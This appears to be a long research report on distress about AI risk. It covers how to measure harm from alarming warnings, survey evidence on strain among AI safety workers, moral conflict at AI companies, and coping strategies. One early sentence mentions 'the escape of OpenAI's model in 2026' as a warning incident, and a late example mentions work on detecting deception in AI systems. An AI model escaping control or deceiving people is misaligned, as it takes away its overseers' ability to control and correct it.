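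Distress may also come from the danger itself. Accurate news coverage of a flood, for example, isn't the main reason its victims are upset. Among the richer countries in Hickman's survey, young people were most worried in Portugal, which had suffered severe wildfires. Peuskens and colleagues cite a large study in which 55% of Australians had already experienced an event such as a bushfire, flood or extreme heatwave.

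This explanation is weaker for human extinction. Nobody has lived through it, so people learn about the danger from warnings or from smaller incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's model in 2026. Messages probably account for a larger share of the fear of extinction than of the fear of floods. Even so, a reader who avoids one frightening article may see the same claim elsewhere the next day, in which case reading the first article would have added little to their distress.

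One study does support a causal effect. Gago and colleagues report that McBride and colleagues (2021) followed people for a year and found that climate concern predicted later psychological distress, though not lower life satisfaction. But that study measured general concern, not exposure to a message. Peuskens and colleagues point out that researchers in this field have not accounted for differences in the content and tone of media coverage. The correlations these researchers report therefore can't show whether a frightening article does more harm than a dull one about the same facts.

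We can still use the correlations to estimate how large the harm would be under pessimistic assumptions. Suppose a warning raises climate anxiety by 0.2 standard deviations, and the whole correlation of -0.296 is due to anxiety lowering well-being. The warning would then lower well-being by 0.2 × 0.296, or about 0.06 standard deviations. If well-being scores followed a normal curve and 5% of readers were already below some threshold for poor well-being, about six more in every 1,000 would fall below it. The effect on the average reader would be small, but if a million people read the warning, about 6,000 more would fall below the threshold.

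### Distress about AI

Polls about AI, such as Quinnipiac's in September 2026, mostly measure concern, not lost sleep or trouble at work. Rethink Priorities' 2023 question about worry in daily life is more useful for estimating distress. Most respondents reported little or no worry, but that may well have changed since.

Therapists began to describe more serious cases in autumn 2026. Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that therapists are seeing more people anxious about AI. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that these fears had become a regular part of her workday, even with clients who don't work in technology. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career.

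These accounts show that some people find AI distressing enough to discuss it in therapy, but not how many. Silicon Valley is not typical of other places, and people in therapy are more likely than others to be anxious. The reports also appeared within a month of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when AI was constantly in the news. A client who would have talked about the climate or an election in another year may have talked about AI instead. Coleman expects the number of such clients to grow exponentially, but a few therapists' impressions are not enough to support that forecast.

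Even a proper survey of therapists can give a misleading impression. Peuskens and colleagues cite one of 573 German psychotherapists, about 72% of whom had patients with climate-related concerns. Suppose each therapist had 50 patients, and only one patient in 40 had such concerns. The share of therapists with at least one of these patients would be

$$1 - 0.975^{50} \approx 72\%$$

A figure that suggests an epidemic could therefore reflect only a small minority of patients. The same arithmetic would apply to a survey of therapists about AI.

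Polls by companies that sell therapy need similar care. These companies have a commercial reason to publicise high figures, and they can get them by asking broad questions such as "Does AI ever make you anxious?" Even honest answers aren't clinical data, which would include diagnoses, scores on a standard questionnaire, and records of how many patients had trouble functioning. Diagnostic manuals have no category for eco-anxiety, as Peuskens and colleagues note, and a clinic would probably record a patient who lies awake over AI as having generalised anxiety. To count such patients, researchers would need clinics to write down what each one was worried about.

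It also matters what people fear. Mark Wilkes, a therapist whom Coleman quotes, uses the phrase "techistential dread" for wondering whether a new technology will "increase opportunities or threaten human thriving". That could describe someone who expects to die, someone who expects to lose a job as a translator, or both. Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, so it probably makes up much of what people call AI anxiety. A researcher could separate the two fears by asking about each in the same way:

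- "In the past two weeks, how often has worry that AI could end human life kept you awake?"
- "In the past two weeks, how often has worry that AI could take your job kept you awake?"

Fear of losing jobs to AI may be more harmful than fear of extinction. Gago and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who worried about themselves and those close to them had poorer mental health, while people who worried about distant strangers or the world as a whole often did not. If this holds for AI, a campaign that switches from extinction to jobs to be less frightening could cause more distress. An extinction warning that mentions "you and everyone you love" could also cause more distress by making the threat personal.

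Young people may be especially sensitive to warnings about work. Most of the British participants in *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions* were more immediately worried about careers and money than about the climate. They answered during the pandemic, when jobs were scarce, so the ranking may have changed. Extinction may also matter more to young people than to older people, since young adults in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey ranked it higher than most other groups did. But people can find a message compelling without being distressed by it, and Hickman's 45% shouldn't be applied to AI. Researchers surveying young people's distress about AI should ask how often specific problems occur instead of whether AI affects their lives at all.

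### Estimating what one message costs

An experiment that measured the distress caused by a warning would need four features:

| Feature | What it rules out | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random exposure | Anxious people choosing to read the warning | Hoes and Gilardi's headlines; Johanna's articles |
| A baseline | Counting distress that people already had | AI Impacts and Kestin and Soares, but for risk estimates |
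| Repeated measures over weeks | Mistaking an unpleasant evening for lasting harm | Not reported in these four studies |
| A threshold for impairment | Counting ordinary worry as harm | Not reported in these four studies |

Researchers have already shown they can randomly assign AI warnings and survey people before and after reading. To estimate the psychological cost, they would need to combine these methods, add questions about functioning, and contact participants again.

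The threshold is the hardest part to set because the climate scale has no agreed cut-off. A simple solution is to use a general questionnaire such as the GAD-7, which has seven questions about anxiety symptoms and established clinical cut-offs. The questions don't mention AI, so participants don't have to judge whether AI caused their symptoms. Researchers can work that out by comparing participants' scores with those of the control group.

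Suppose 5% of people in both groups are above the cut-off at the start. A month later, the share is 6.5% among those who read the warning and 5.5% in the control group. The warning's cost is the difference between the two changes:

$$(6.5 - 5) - (5.5 - 5) = 1 \text{ percentage point}$$

One reader in 100 crossed the cut-off because of the warning. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed to the warning the whole 1.5 percentage point increase in the share of readers past the cut-off, although a third of that increase would have happened anyway.

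Researchers would need about 8,800 people in each group at follow-up to have the usual 80% chance of detecting such a small difference. A smaller team could use the average symptom score as its main outcome, since an average uses information from everyone, not just people near the cut-off. If a clinician approved the study and participants could get help, the team could also recruit people who were already anxious, because harm is probably more common among them.

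The effect of reading one article is also a poor guide to the effect of a year of alarming news. McLean notes that making people anxious on purpose is ethically difficult, and longer exposure makes it more so. To avoid this, researchers could recruit people who already read about AI risk every day, pay a random half to stop for a month, and compare symptoms in the two groups. If those who stopped slept better, their usual reading had probably been making their sleep worse. The result would apply only to heavy readers, but they see the messages most often.

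A campaign could then weigh the distress a message causes against the action it prompts. If a frightening draft prompted twice as many letters to legislators as a milder one, the campaign would still have to decide whether the extra letters justified the extra distress, but it would know how large each was.

### What helps distressed readers

Most worried readers don't need treatment. Kühner told Dunne that climate anxiety is normally a healthy reaction to a real threat, but that people need mental health support if it disturbs their sleep or daily functioning. The same test is sensible for anxiety about AI. Someone who thinks about extinction every day but works, sleeps and sees friends is better off than someone who thinks about it less often but has stopped going to lectures.

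Therapists commonly treat anxiety by helping people see that a feared event is less threatening than it seems. Peuskens and colleagues warn that this may be inappropriate for climate change because the threat is real. They suggest acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to notice frightening thoughts without fighting them or debating whether they are true, and then act on what matters to them. They recommend it mainly because it suits a real threat. They also mention approaches that researchers are still exploring, such as nature-based art therapy.

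A therapist can use this method without having an opinion on AI, which helps because few therapists will know whether a client's forecast is reasonable. Facts may also help some clients. If a client is certain that everyone will be dead in two years, the therapist can correct the mistake without denying the danger by explaining that most AI researchers hold a much less extreme view, and that their median estimate of the risk was 5%.

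Friends and campaigners often recommend taking action. This may give people company and a sense of purpose, which Ojala's teenagers with high well-being also had, but McLean's results suggest that it probably won't reduce the anxiety itself. Gago and colleagues also describe research in which people felt powerless or burned out when their efforts seemed to make no difference, and Peuskens and colleagues warn that trying to cut one's carbon footprint could lead people with obsessive-compulsive disorder to check even more. An anxious volunteer is probably better off with a task that has a clear end, such as one letter or one meeting, than with an open-ended duty to save the world.

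Gago and colleagues also describe a model by Panu Pihkala, in which people cope by taking action, working through their feelings, and deliberately taking time away from the subject. For AI, time away could mean reading the news only once a day and never in bed. The evidence that less news reduces distress is mostly correlational, but a reader can safely try it for two weeks and see whether they sleep better.

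Anyone who is thinking about suicide needs help immediately, whether or not AI is the reason. Dunne lists numbers to call: 988 in the United States, 111 in the United Kingdom and 13 11 14 in Australia.

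## Recognising strain among people who work on AI risk

People who work on AI risk can't avoid alarming news, because reading it is part of their job. Most of those who answered a 2026 survey said the work was psychologically hard, though few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common these problems are, and the survey can't show whether fear of catastrophe causes them.

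### What Greenberg's survey found

Spencer Greenberg runs Clearer Thinking, a website of psychological tools. He described the survey in June 2026 in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Respondents chose from a list the challenges they had faced in their work:

| Challenge | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
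| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

The median respondent chose six. On other questions, 52% said these challenges had hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

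These figures come from self-reports, which are much looser than diagnoses. Greenberg notes that "burnout" means different things to different people, from losing motivation to being too stressed to function. The survey also combined hopelessness with depression because they so often occur together. Someone who sleeps well but thinks the field will fail could therefore have ticked the same box as someone who can't get out of bed.

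A list also prompts people to report problems they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. When people described their challenges in their own words, only about 9% mentioned fear of death and about 13% mentioned loneliness or relationships. These lower figures are probably closer to the share of people for whom each is a major problem.

The survey could also miss benefits. One question asked how hard the work had been on people's mental health. A couple of respondents, including one who had felt hopeless before starting the work, complained that they had no way to answer that it had helped.

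### Who answered

Some respondents worked not on AI but on animal welfare or on building the community around effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Greenberg gave no separate figures for AI safety, so some of the 59% may have been worn down by thinking about factory farms.

About 80 people took part, though the number varied from 60 to 110 depending on the question. If they were a random sample of 80, the margin of error on the burnout figure would be

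$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{80}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points either way, giving a range from 48% to 70%. The difference between 59% for burnout and 56% for guilt therefore means very little.

But the sample probably wasn't random. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, almost certainly for this survey, and may have recruited people elsewhere. The invitation said the survey was about the psychological challenges of high-impact work, so people with such challenges had more reason to click. In Hickman and colleagues' climate survey, by contrast, young people learned the topic only after opening the questionnaire.

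Suppose that only 32% of people in these fields have experienced burnout, but that they are three times as likely as others to respond. They would make up

$$\frac{3 \times 0.32}{3 \times 0.32 + 0.68} \approx 59\%$$

of the answers. The bias could also run the other way. Clearer Thinking invited people who had left the field, but those who left exhausted may have stopped reading the forum. The results show that dozens of people are struggling, which is reason enough for employers to take the problem seriously. They don't show that most people in AI safety are burned out.

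### What therapists and workers describe

Testimony can't supply the missing rate, but it gives a better idea of what the strain is like. In 2023 a psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety described six patterns, with a short story about each:

- **Everything else seems pointless.** An engineer quits an anti-ageing start-up because AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing, then wonders whether to bother flossing.
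- **Nobody is in control.** An anxious woman can't find out whether she has one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her feel worse.
- **Nobody else cares.** A researcher who lives far from other AI safety workers talks about his work at a family birthday party, and his relatives are only mildly curious.
- **The rest of life disappears.** A student thinks about AI safety all the time until he burns out, and then becomes depressed because he can't work on it.
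- **Everyone else is smarter.** A graduate applies to several organisations, gets rejected by all of them and takes an unrelated job to pay the bills.
- **Perhaps the fear is exaggerated.** A computer scientist finds the arguments solid but starts to doubt herself because many eminent colleagues aren't worried.

The therapist sees only people who seek help, and has a commercial reason to present their problems as a specialty. When a reader not involved in AI safety reported nearly all of these problems, the therapist agreed that the problems weren't unique to the field but said they were far more common among clients who worked in it.

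Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, and they described how problems can develop over time. Newcomers may feel excited because they have learned something important and found a way to help. Later, some feel a constant, low-level sense of emergency, check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. After longer in the field, some alternate between frantic work and collapse, and others decide that nothing they do matters. If this is typical, a new recruit's enthusiasm is a poor predictor of how they will be doing two years later.

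One popular explanation is that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope, and rarely from overwork. Its main evidence is that many people have taken weeks or months off and come back to the same problem. This suggests that tiredness wasn't the whole cause, but someone who returned to a bad manager would have the same experience.

Greenberg's figures are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this claim. Only 29% of respondents reported hopelessness or depression, so at least half of the 59% who reported burnout did not. The claim may still be right about the most severe cases, which the survey didn't separate from milder ones.

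### Whether the danger or the job causes the strain

People who believe their work could help prevent extinction have an obvious reason to find it distressing. They also work in a competitive field with many short contracts, which is stressful whatever the subject. Critics of the first explanation say it is flattering because it lets people attribute ordinary stress to the exceptional importance of their work.

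Some evidence suggests that jobs in AI safety are insecure. Organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places on AI safety research fellowships in 2026, while AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time positions, according to a 2025 estimate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many fellowships last only a few months and the estimate probably missed some jobs. Still, many fellows must soon compete for another place, a grant or a job. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, has recently accepted 4% to 7% of applicants. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had also done another.

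Work can also extend into private life. In the San Francisco Bay Area, someone may talk about AI safety at lunch, at an evening event and at home with housemates who work on it too. Participants in one summer programme there also described unclear expectations and senior colleagues who forgot anything that wasn't urgent. These are individual accounts, though, from an unusually intense setting.

To test whether AI safety is unusual, a participant in an online discussion of the survey used an AI model to find figures for early-career academics, who also compete for short contracts:

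| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had difficulty | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of PhD students often had imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
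| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% of doctoral researchers were severely or very severely lonely |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns |

The questions behind the two columns differ in almost every row, though the columns look similar. Little can be concluded from the gap between 54% and 17% for anxiety, because ticking "anxiety or worry" is much easier than reaching a clinical threshold. A student can rank work–life balance as a top concern and still stop thinking about work in the evening. The samples differ too. The imposter figure comes from 302 Australian students, and the loneliness figure from 222 researchers in the Berlin area during the pandemic. Some of the academics may also have chosen to respond because they were struggling.

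Even asking both groups identical questions wouldn't establish the cause of their distress, because they could be equally distressed for different reasons. One reply to the comparison was that academia has low pay and little job security, whereas AI safety is well funded, so similar distress would suggest that catastrophic risk causes some of the distress in AI safety. This argument depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and many apparently aren't.

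The most common complaints in Greenberg's survey, such as trouble switching off and feeling inadequate, are familiar to people in many demanding jobs. Hopelessness and fear of death, the complaints most closely tied to catastrophe, were among the least common. This is modest evidence that working conditions account for much of the strain. But working conditions and fear of catastrophe can also act together. A programme manager in the field suggested that people burn out even without very long hours because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. A researcher who answers messages at midnight may be worried about extinction, the end of her fellowship, or both.

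A survey could separate the causes better by recording people's estimates of the risk and the length of their contracts. Suppose it found the following rates of burnout:

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Three-month fellowship | Permanent job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 35% |
| 5% | 55% | 30% |

In this invented example, the type of job makes a difference of 25 points and the belief only 5. People on fellowships may also be younger or more anxious to begin with, so following the same people as they move into permanent jobs would be better still.

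Clearer Thinking could also compare its AI safety respondents with those working on animal welfare, who face distressing material but don't expect the problem they work on to kill them. But with about 40 people in each group, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 31 points or more.

### The estimate of lost output

In the summer of 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that mental health problems reduce AI safety's total output by about 6% to 7%. The figure was a rough estimate from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, with an 80% confidence interval of about 3% to 13%. The writer had only skimmed the model's supporting report but found the conclusion fairly reasonable, and guessed that the real loss was larger.

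The estimate needs a figure that Greenberg's survey didn't collect, namely how much less people get done. If the 52% who reported at least moderate harm to their effectiveness account for the whole loss, a total of 6.5% implies that each of them loses

$$\frac{6.5\%}{0.52} = 12.5\%$$

of their output on average. That is believable, but so are other values. If each lost 5%, the field would lose 2.6%, and if each lost 30%, it would lose almost 16%. Both results fall outside the model's interval, even before allowing for the chance that struggling people were more likely to answer the survey.

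A group-therapy provider says that results from earlier participants suggest a possible gain of four to eight productive hours a week, or 10% to 20% of a 40-hour week. This range includes the earlier figure of 12.5%, but the participants had signed up because they wanted help, and the provider was recruiting more participants.

The baseline for this loss is also unclear. People in any demanding job lose some output to stress, so removing the fear of catastrophe wouldn't recover all of that output. Another forum user pointed out that believing the stakes are high also persuades people to change careers and work hard. Without that belief, they might be calmer but working on something else.

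For a field with 1,100 full-time staff, a loss of 6.5% would equal the work of about 70 people. That is large enough to investigate, but the estimate is little more than a guess. Employers could improve it by tracking sick leave and resignations, and asking staff how many hours of work they lost in the past month.

### Moral conflict over working at AI companies

Some people are troubled more by the possibility that their own work contributes to the danger than by the danger itself. Rodriguez gathered from the therapists that some people can no longer relate well to close friends because they disagree about, for example, how soon superintelligent AI will arrive or whether it is acceptable to do safety research at a company like OpenAI. Someone who fears extinction may see a friend who takes such a job as helping to cause it.

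Several researchers described this conflict publicly in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. His resignation brought the subject wide public attention, and he left the industry. According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

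In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, written about two weeks after leaving, Joe Benton (2026) describes many former colleagues as "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". Benton says they feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton's solution was to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems.

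Others share this fear but stay in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed.

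On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In an open letter (Bengio, 2026), he admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years through motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue with work he loved. After ChatGPT appeared, he could no longer reconcile that work with what he knew. He quotes Coxon, who describes an atmosphere of "almost resignation" at the companies, where people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

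Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. His main objection is that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, which the letter says needs more people. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but motivated reasoning can affect people who leave as well as people who stay, because both want to believe they made the right choice.

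These accounts come from a few people, most of whom chose to leave. They show that some researchers feel this conflict, but not how many do or whether those who resign feel better afterwards. Moral conflict is also not a sign of illness. A researcher who lies awake because she thinks her employer is endangering people may have judged the situation correctly. Treatment could help her sleep, but she would still have to decide whether to stay.

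### Telling strain, burnout, depression and lost confidence apart

Someone who says "I can't see the point of this project any more" may be tired, burned out or depressed, or may have noticed that the project is failing. The table gives some rough signs, but they can't replace a clinician's assessment.

| | Typical signs | What happens away from work | Attitude to other things |
|---|---|---|---|
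| Chronic strain | Trouble switching off, waking up tense, guilt about resting | Usually eases after real rest, then returns | Still enjoys friends and hobbies, but feels distracted |
| Burnout | Exhaustion, detachment from the work, a sense of achieving little | A weekend isn't enough, and dread returns before work does | Often still cares about life outside the job |
| Depression | Low mood or loss of interest on most days, changes in sleep or appetite, feeling worthless | Continues on holiday | Most things seem joyless or pointless |
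| Reasoned loss of confidence | Can name the evidence, such as a failed experiment or a better rival method | Mood may be normal throughout | Has energy for a different project |

Two questions are especially useful for deciding whether hopelessness is causing a person's distress or is a symptom of depression. The first is whether the hopelessness extends beyond AI. A researcher who has given up on one method but looks forward to trying another has probably changed her mind about the method. If she also expects her friendships and her sister's wedding plans to fail, depression is more likely. The second is whether the pessimism about AI or the distress came first. If she thought for years that the odds were poor but felt fine, her forecast alone is unlikely to explain why she has felt terrible since March.

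The categories can overlap. Someone may be depressed and also have good reasons to think a project is failing. It therefore makes sense to check each separately, for instance by seeing a doctor about the symptoms and asking a trusted colleague about the reasoning. It is also better not to make an irreversible decision, such as leaving the field, while feeling especially low, if the decision can safely wait.

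Respondents to Greenberg's survey advised newcomers to act on early signs, such as a small drop in motivation or several nights of poor sleep. At that stage a change in workload or a talk with a manager may be enough. It is time to see a doctor or therapist if:

- low mood or loss of interest has lasted most of the day, nearly every day, for two weeks, which is the minimum period for diagnosing major depression
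- worry or poor sleep regularly interferes with work, meals or relationships
- exhaustion continues after proper time off, since physical conditions such as anaemia or thyroid disease can also cause it
- alcohol or other drugs have become the usual way to switch off

At a doctor's appointment, it helps to begin with specific symptoms, such as "I have slept four hours a night since August", because the doctor can assess these regardless of their views on AI. Anyone who is thinking about suicide or can't keep themselves safe should contact emergency services or a crisis line immediately.

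## Keeping sound judgment while expecting a possible catastrophe

A person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone still has to choose projects, decide whether to have children and notice when a plan is failing. Experiments suggest that stress makes people slightly worse at such judgments for about an hour. Researchers know much less about the effects of years of dread, so most advice on thinking clearly about catastrophe comes from personal experience.

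### How short-term stress affects decisions

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Starcke and Brand pooled 32 laboratory studies in which researchers stressed some participants and then had everyone make decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as choosing between gambles. Stressed people took more risks, chased rewards more and made worse choices overall (d = 0.17). This effect is small, meaning a random stressed person would choose worse than a random unstressed one about 55% of the time.

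According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, stress had this effect only in tasks where chasing rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. Starcke and Brand suggest two explanations. Stress may alter dopamine release, so that people focus on large, immediate rewards and neglect possible losses. It may also weaken mental control, so that people choose before considering all the options.

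Findings conflict on who takes more risks under stress. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* describes some studies in which stressed men became bolder and stressed women more cautious, some in which stressed men became more cautious, and others with no sex difference. *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* also cites evidence that stress can help by sharpening attention and speeding up learning from feedback. Nobody can therefore predict from these averages what mistakes a particular frightened researcher will make.

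The gambles may also be a poor model for AI, because the odds of an AI catastrophe are unknown. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) found that stress changed how people handled gambles with known odds but not how much they disliked gambles with unknown odds. The experiment had only 75 participants, though, and could have missed a small effect.

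Another 2016 meta-analysis, by Shields and colleagues, examined how stress affects the mental abilities people use to plan and control their behaviour. Stress impaired working memory (holding information in mind) and cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or ideas). It also seemed to make people worse at ignoring distractions but better at stopping a habitual response. Dang (2017) argues in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* that the last two results depend on misclassified tests, while Shields (2017) replies in *Response* that the classification was based on earlier research. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a brief improvement in flexibility, contrary to the meta-analysis.

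*Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, which tested whether people under stress know when they are right, may be the most relevant experiment for forecasters. Good confidence judgments are calibrated, so that people who say they are 80% sure, for example, are right 80% of the time. They are also sensitive, meaning that people feel more confident about their correct answers than about their mistakes. Stress reduced this sensitivity. A frightened researcher may therefore find it harder to tell which of her judgments to trust, and feeling more certain, as the Harvard audience did after Soares's talk, is weak evidence that she has become more accurate.

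### How fear affects risk estimates

Fear can raise people's estimates of dangers unrelated to its cause. Johnson and Tversky (1983) had people read a newspaper-style account of a death and then estimate how often people die from various causes. The story raised their estimates generally, including for causes unlike the one they had read about. Someone who has just had bad news about a relative's health might judge an AI catastrophe more likely without having learned anything about AI.

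Anger seems to affect judgments of risk differently from fear. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned a national sample of Americans to tasks that made them feel either fear or anger. The angry people gave lower estimates of future risks than the frightened people did. If the result applies to AI, a researcher who is angry with AI companies could underestimate the danger they pose.

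Neither experiment shows that frightened people are wrong. If someone's estimate was too low, fear could move it closer to the truth. The problem is that the estimate then depends on how the person feels as well as on the evidence.

### What a stressful hour can't show about years of dread

In a typical experiment, reported in *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions* (Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues, 2016), 20 people did a fast mental addition test while 20 others rested. The test raised people's heart rates and made them feel stressed, but it ended after a few minutes. *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* defines acute stress as a response to temporary challenges, whereas the expectation of human extinction has no obvious end.

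Years of dread could impair judgment more than a laboratory test does, because they wear people down, or less, because people get used to them. Real decisions also allow more time. A participant has to pick a gamble immediately, whereas a researcher choosing a job can sleep on it and ask a friend.

Some research has examined longer periods of stress. *The Relationship Between Perceived Stress and Subjective Cognitive Decline* looked at how stress during the COVID-19 pandemic related to people's sense that their memory and thinking were getting worse. Worried people may notice ordinary lapses more, so such reports can't establish a real decline. The researchers also say the direct effect of stress on thinking is not entirely clear.

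The laboratory results are a good reason not to make a major decision in the hour after reading alarming news, but they give little reason to dismiss someone's forecast because that person has been worried for years.

### Dying with dignity or playing to one's outs

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but most of the argument was serious. He thought humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and wanted people to keep working anyway.

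*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the problem he was trying to solve. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing at all, even when one option is clearly better than the others. They could try to change their psychology so that low odds don't discourage them, but this is hard. They could change their beliefs, which risks self-deception. Yudkowsky instead changed the goal. People should aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If a project raises the probability of survival from p to q, its contribution is

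$$\log_2\left(\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}\right)$$

Doubling the odds of survival earns one point, so raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. This lets even a very pessimistic person see progress.

Dignity points are better for morale than for calculation. Suppose one plan gives a certain 0.5% chance of survival, and another gives an even chance of either 0.1% or 1%. The second plan is better because its average chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so a person who maximised dignity points would choose the first plan.

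Yudkowsky's warning about convenient assumptions is more useful. Someone may reason that if a certain obstacle is real, everyone is doomed, so they might as well assume it isn't. Yudkowsky points out that people rarely do this only once. If their plan depends on five such assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, there is only about a 3% chance that all five are true. He also rejects lying and other unethical schemes, partly because they would almost certainly fail to save anyone.

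Jeffrey Ladish agrees with most of the strategy but dislikes its name. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he says that "dying with dignity" makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. The player knows they will probably lose but plans around drawing those cards.

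Readers of Ladish's essay objected that a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways in which AI could turn out well. A person who thinks they have found the only out might take drastic action and ruin outs they hadn't noticed. One reader added that harmful plans are much easier to invent than successful ones. Ladish agreed that this was a real concern. He said he didn't currently know of any outs, so for him the strategy mostly meant looking for some.

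No experiment has compared the two slogans. Some readers said Yudkowsky's essay had persuaded them to start working on AI safety, while others found it demoralising. Ladish reports that a leading researcher lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky constantly predict failure. People can reasonably use whichever slogan keeps them working. The warning about convenient assumptions applies to both, whatever a person's temperament, because it follows from multiplying probabilities.

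### Guilt, disorientation and acceptance

In his essay series "Replacing Guilt", Nate Soares argues that people can work hard on a terrible problem without feeling terrible. He imagines that everyone has an internal meter for grimness. If it tracked the state of the world, it would be stuck at the maximum, so he suggests matching it to the task at hand. A person can be grim while finishing a difficult piece of work and cheerful at a picnic the same afternoon.

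The evidence for this is indirect. McLean's climate study found no sign that extra anxiety leads to more action. But guilt may motivate people in ways that anxiety doesn't. Greenberg concedes in his interview with 80,000 Hours that harsh self-criticism often improves performance, but says it does a lot of psychological harm. He suggests trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small tasks first.

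In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), Anna Salamon describes a different danger, that new beliefs about AI can disrupt ordinary good sense. Salamon helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs reasoning workshops. Over 12 years she talked to hundreds of people who were starting to take radical AI scenarios seriously, and she compares their experience to losing a childhood religion. Some wondered whether they could ever justify buying hot cocoa again. Others could no longer enjoy a day at the beach, or thought the stakes might excuse dishonesty.

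Salamon thinks her own workshops may have contributed. People arrive with habits that protect them from bad ideas, such as distrusting absurd claims, saying "I don't know", and pursuing several goals instead of one. Those habits can stop people from thinking about AI risk at all, so teachers are tempted to weaken the habits. But a person who has learned to ignore the feeling that an idea is absurd will find it harder to reject absurd ideas later.

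Kaj Sotala, a writer who went through much of this himself, offered another explanation in reply to Salamon. He thinks he already felt guilty and worthless, and that arguments about AI gave him new reasons to feel that way. He recovered fully only after dealing with those feelings. Ben Pace, who works on the online forum where the essay appeared, described his own disorientation at university as a temporary problem on the way to a better life. These accounts can't show how common such disruption is, and people who broke off contact with the community probably didn't reply. The accounts do suggest that a sudden urge to reorganise one's whole life may fade.

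Greenberg recommends accepting that catastrophe is possible while still trying to prevent it. By acceptance, he means no longer protesting that this can't be happening. His example is a patient who will probably die within a year but could improve the odds with treatment. Denial might lead the patient to skip treatment, and constant terror would make it harder to follow.

Rodriguez adds that some people in Greenberg's survey said they became less anxious once they began working on the problem. McLean surveyed people monthly and found no such effect for climate action. McLean's result is stronger evidence, though on a different subject, because Greenberg's respondents were recalling past feelings and people whom the work made more anxious may have already quit.

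### Comparing two projects when catastrophe looks likely

Suppose a researcher named Mara puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%. She can help write a rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, or she can join a team trying to detect deception in AI systems. To choose between them, she needs to know how much each project would lower that chance, not just how high it is.

For each project, she estimates the chance that it works, how far it would lower the risk if it did, and how much of that success would depend on her. The detection team is popular and could easily hire someone almost as good, so little of its success would depend on her.

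| Project | Chance it works | Reduction if it works | Share that depends on Mara | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 30% | 0.1 points | 50% | 0.015 points |
| Detecting deception | 5% | 1 point | 20% | 0.010 points |

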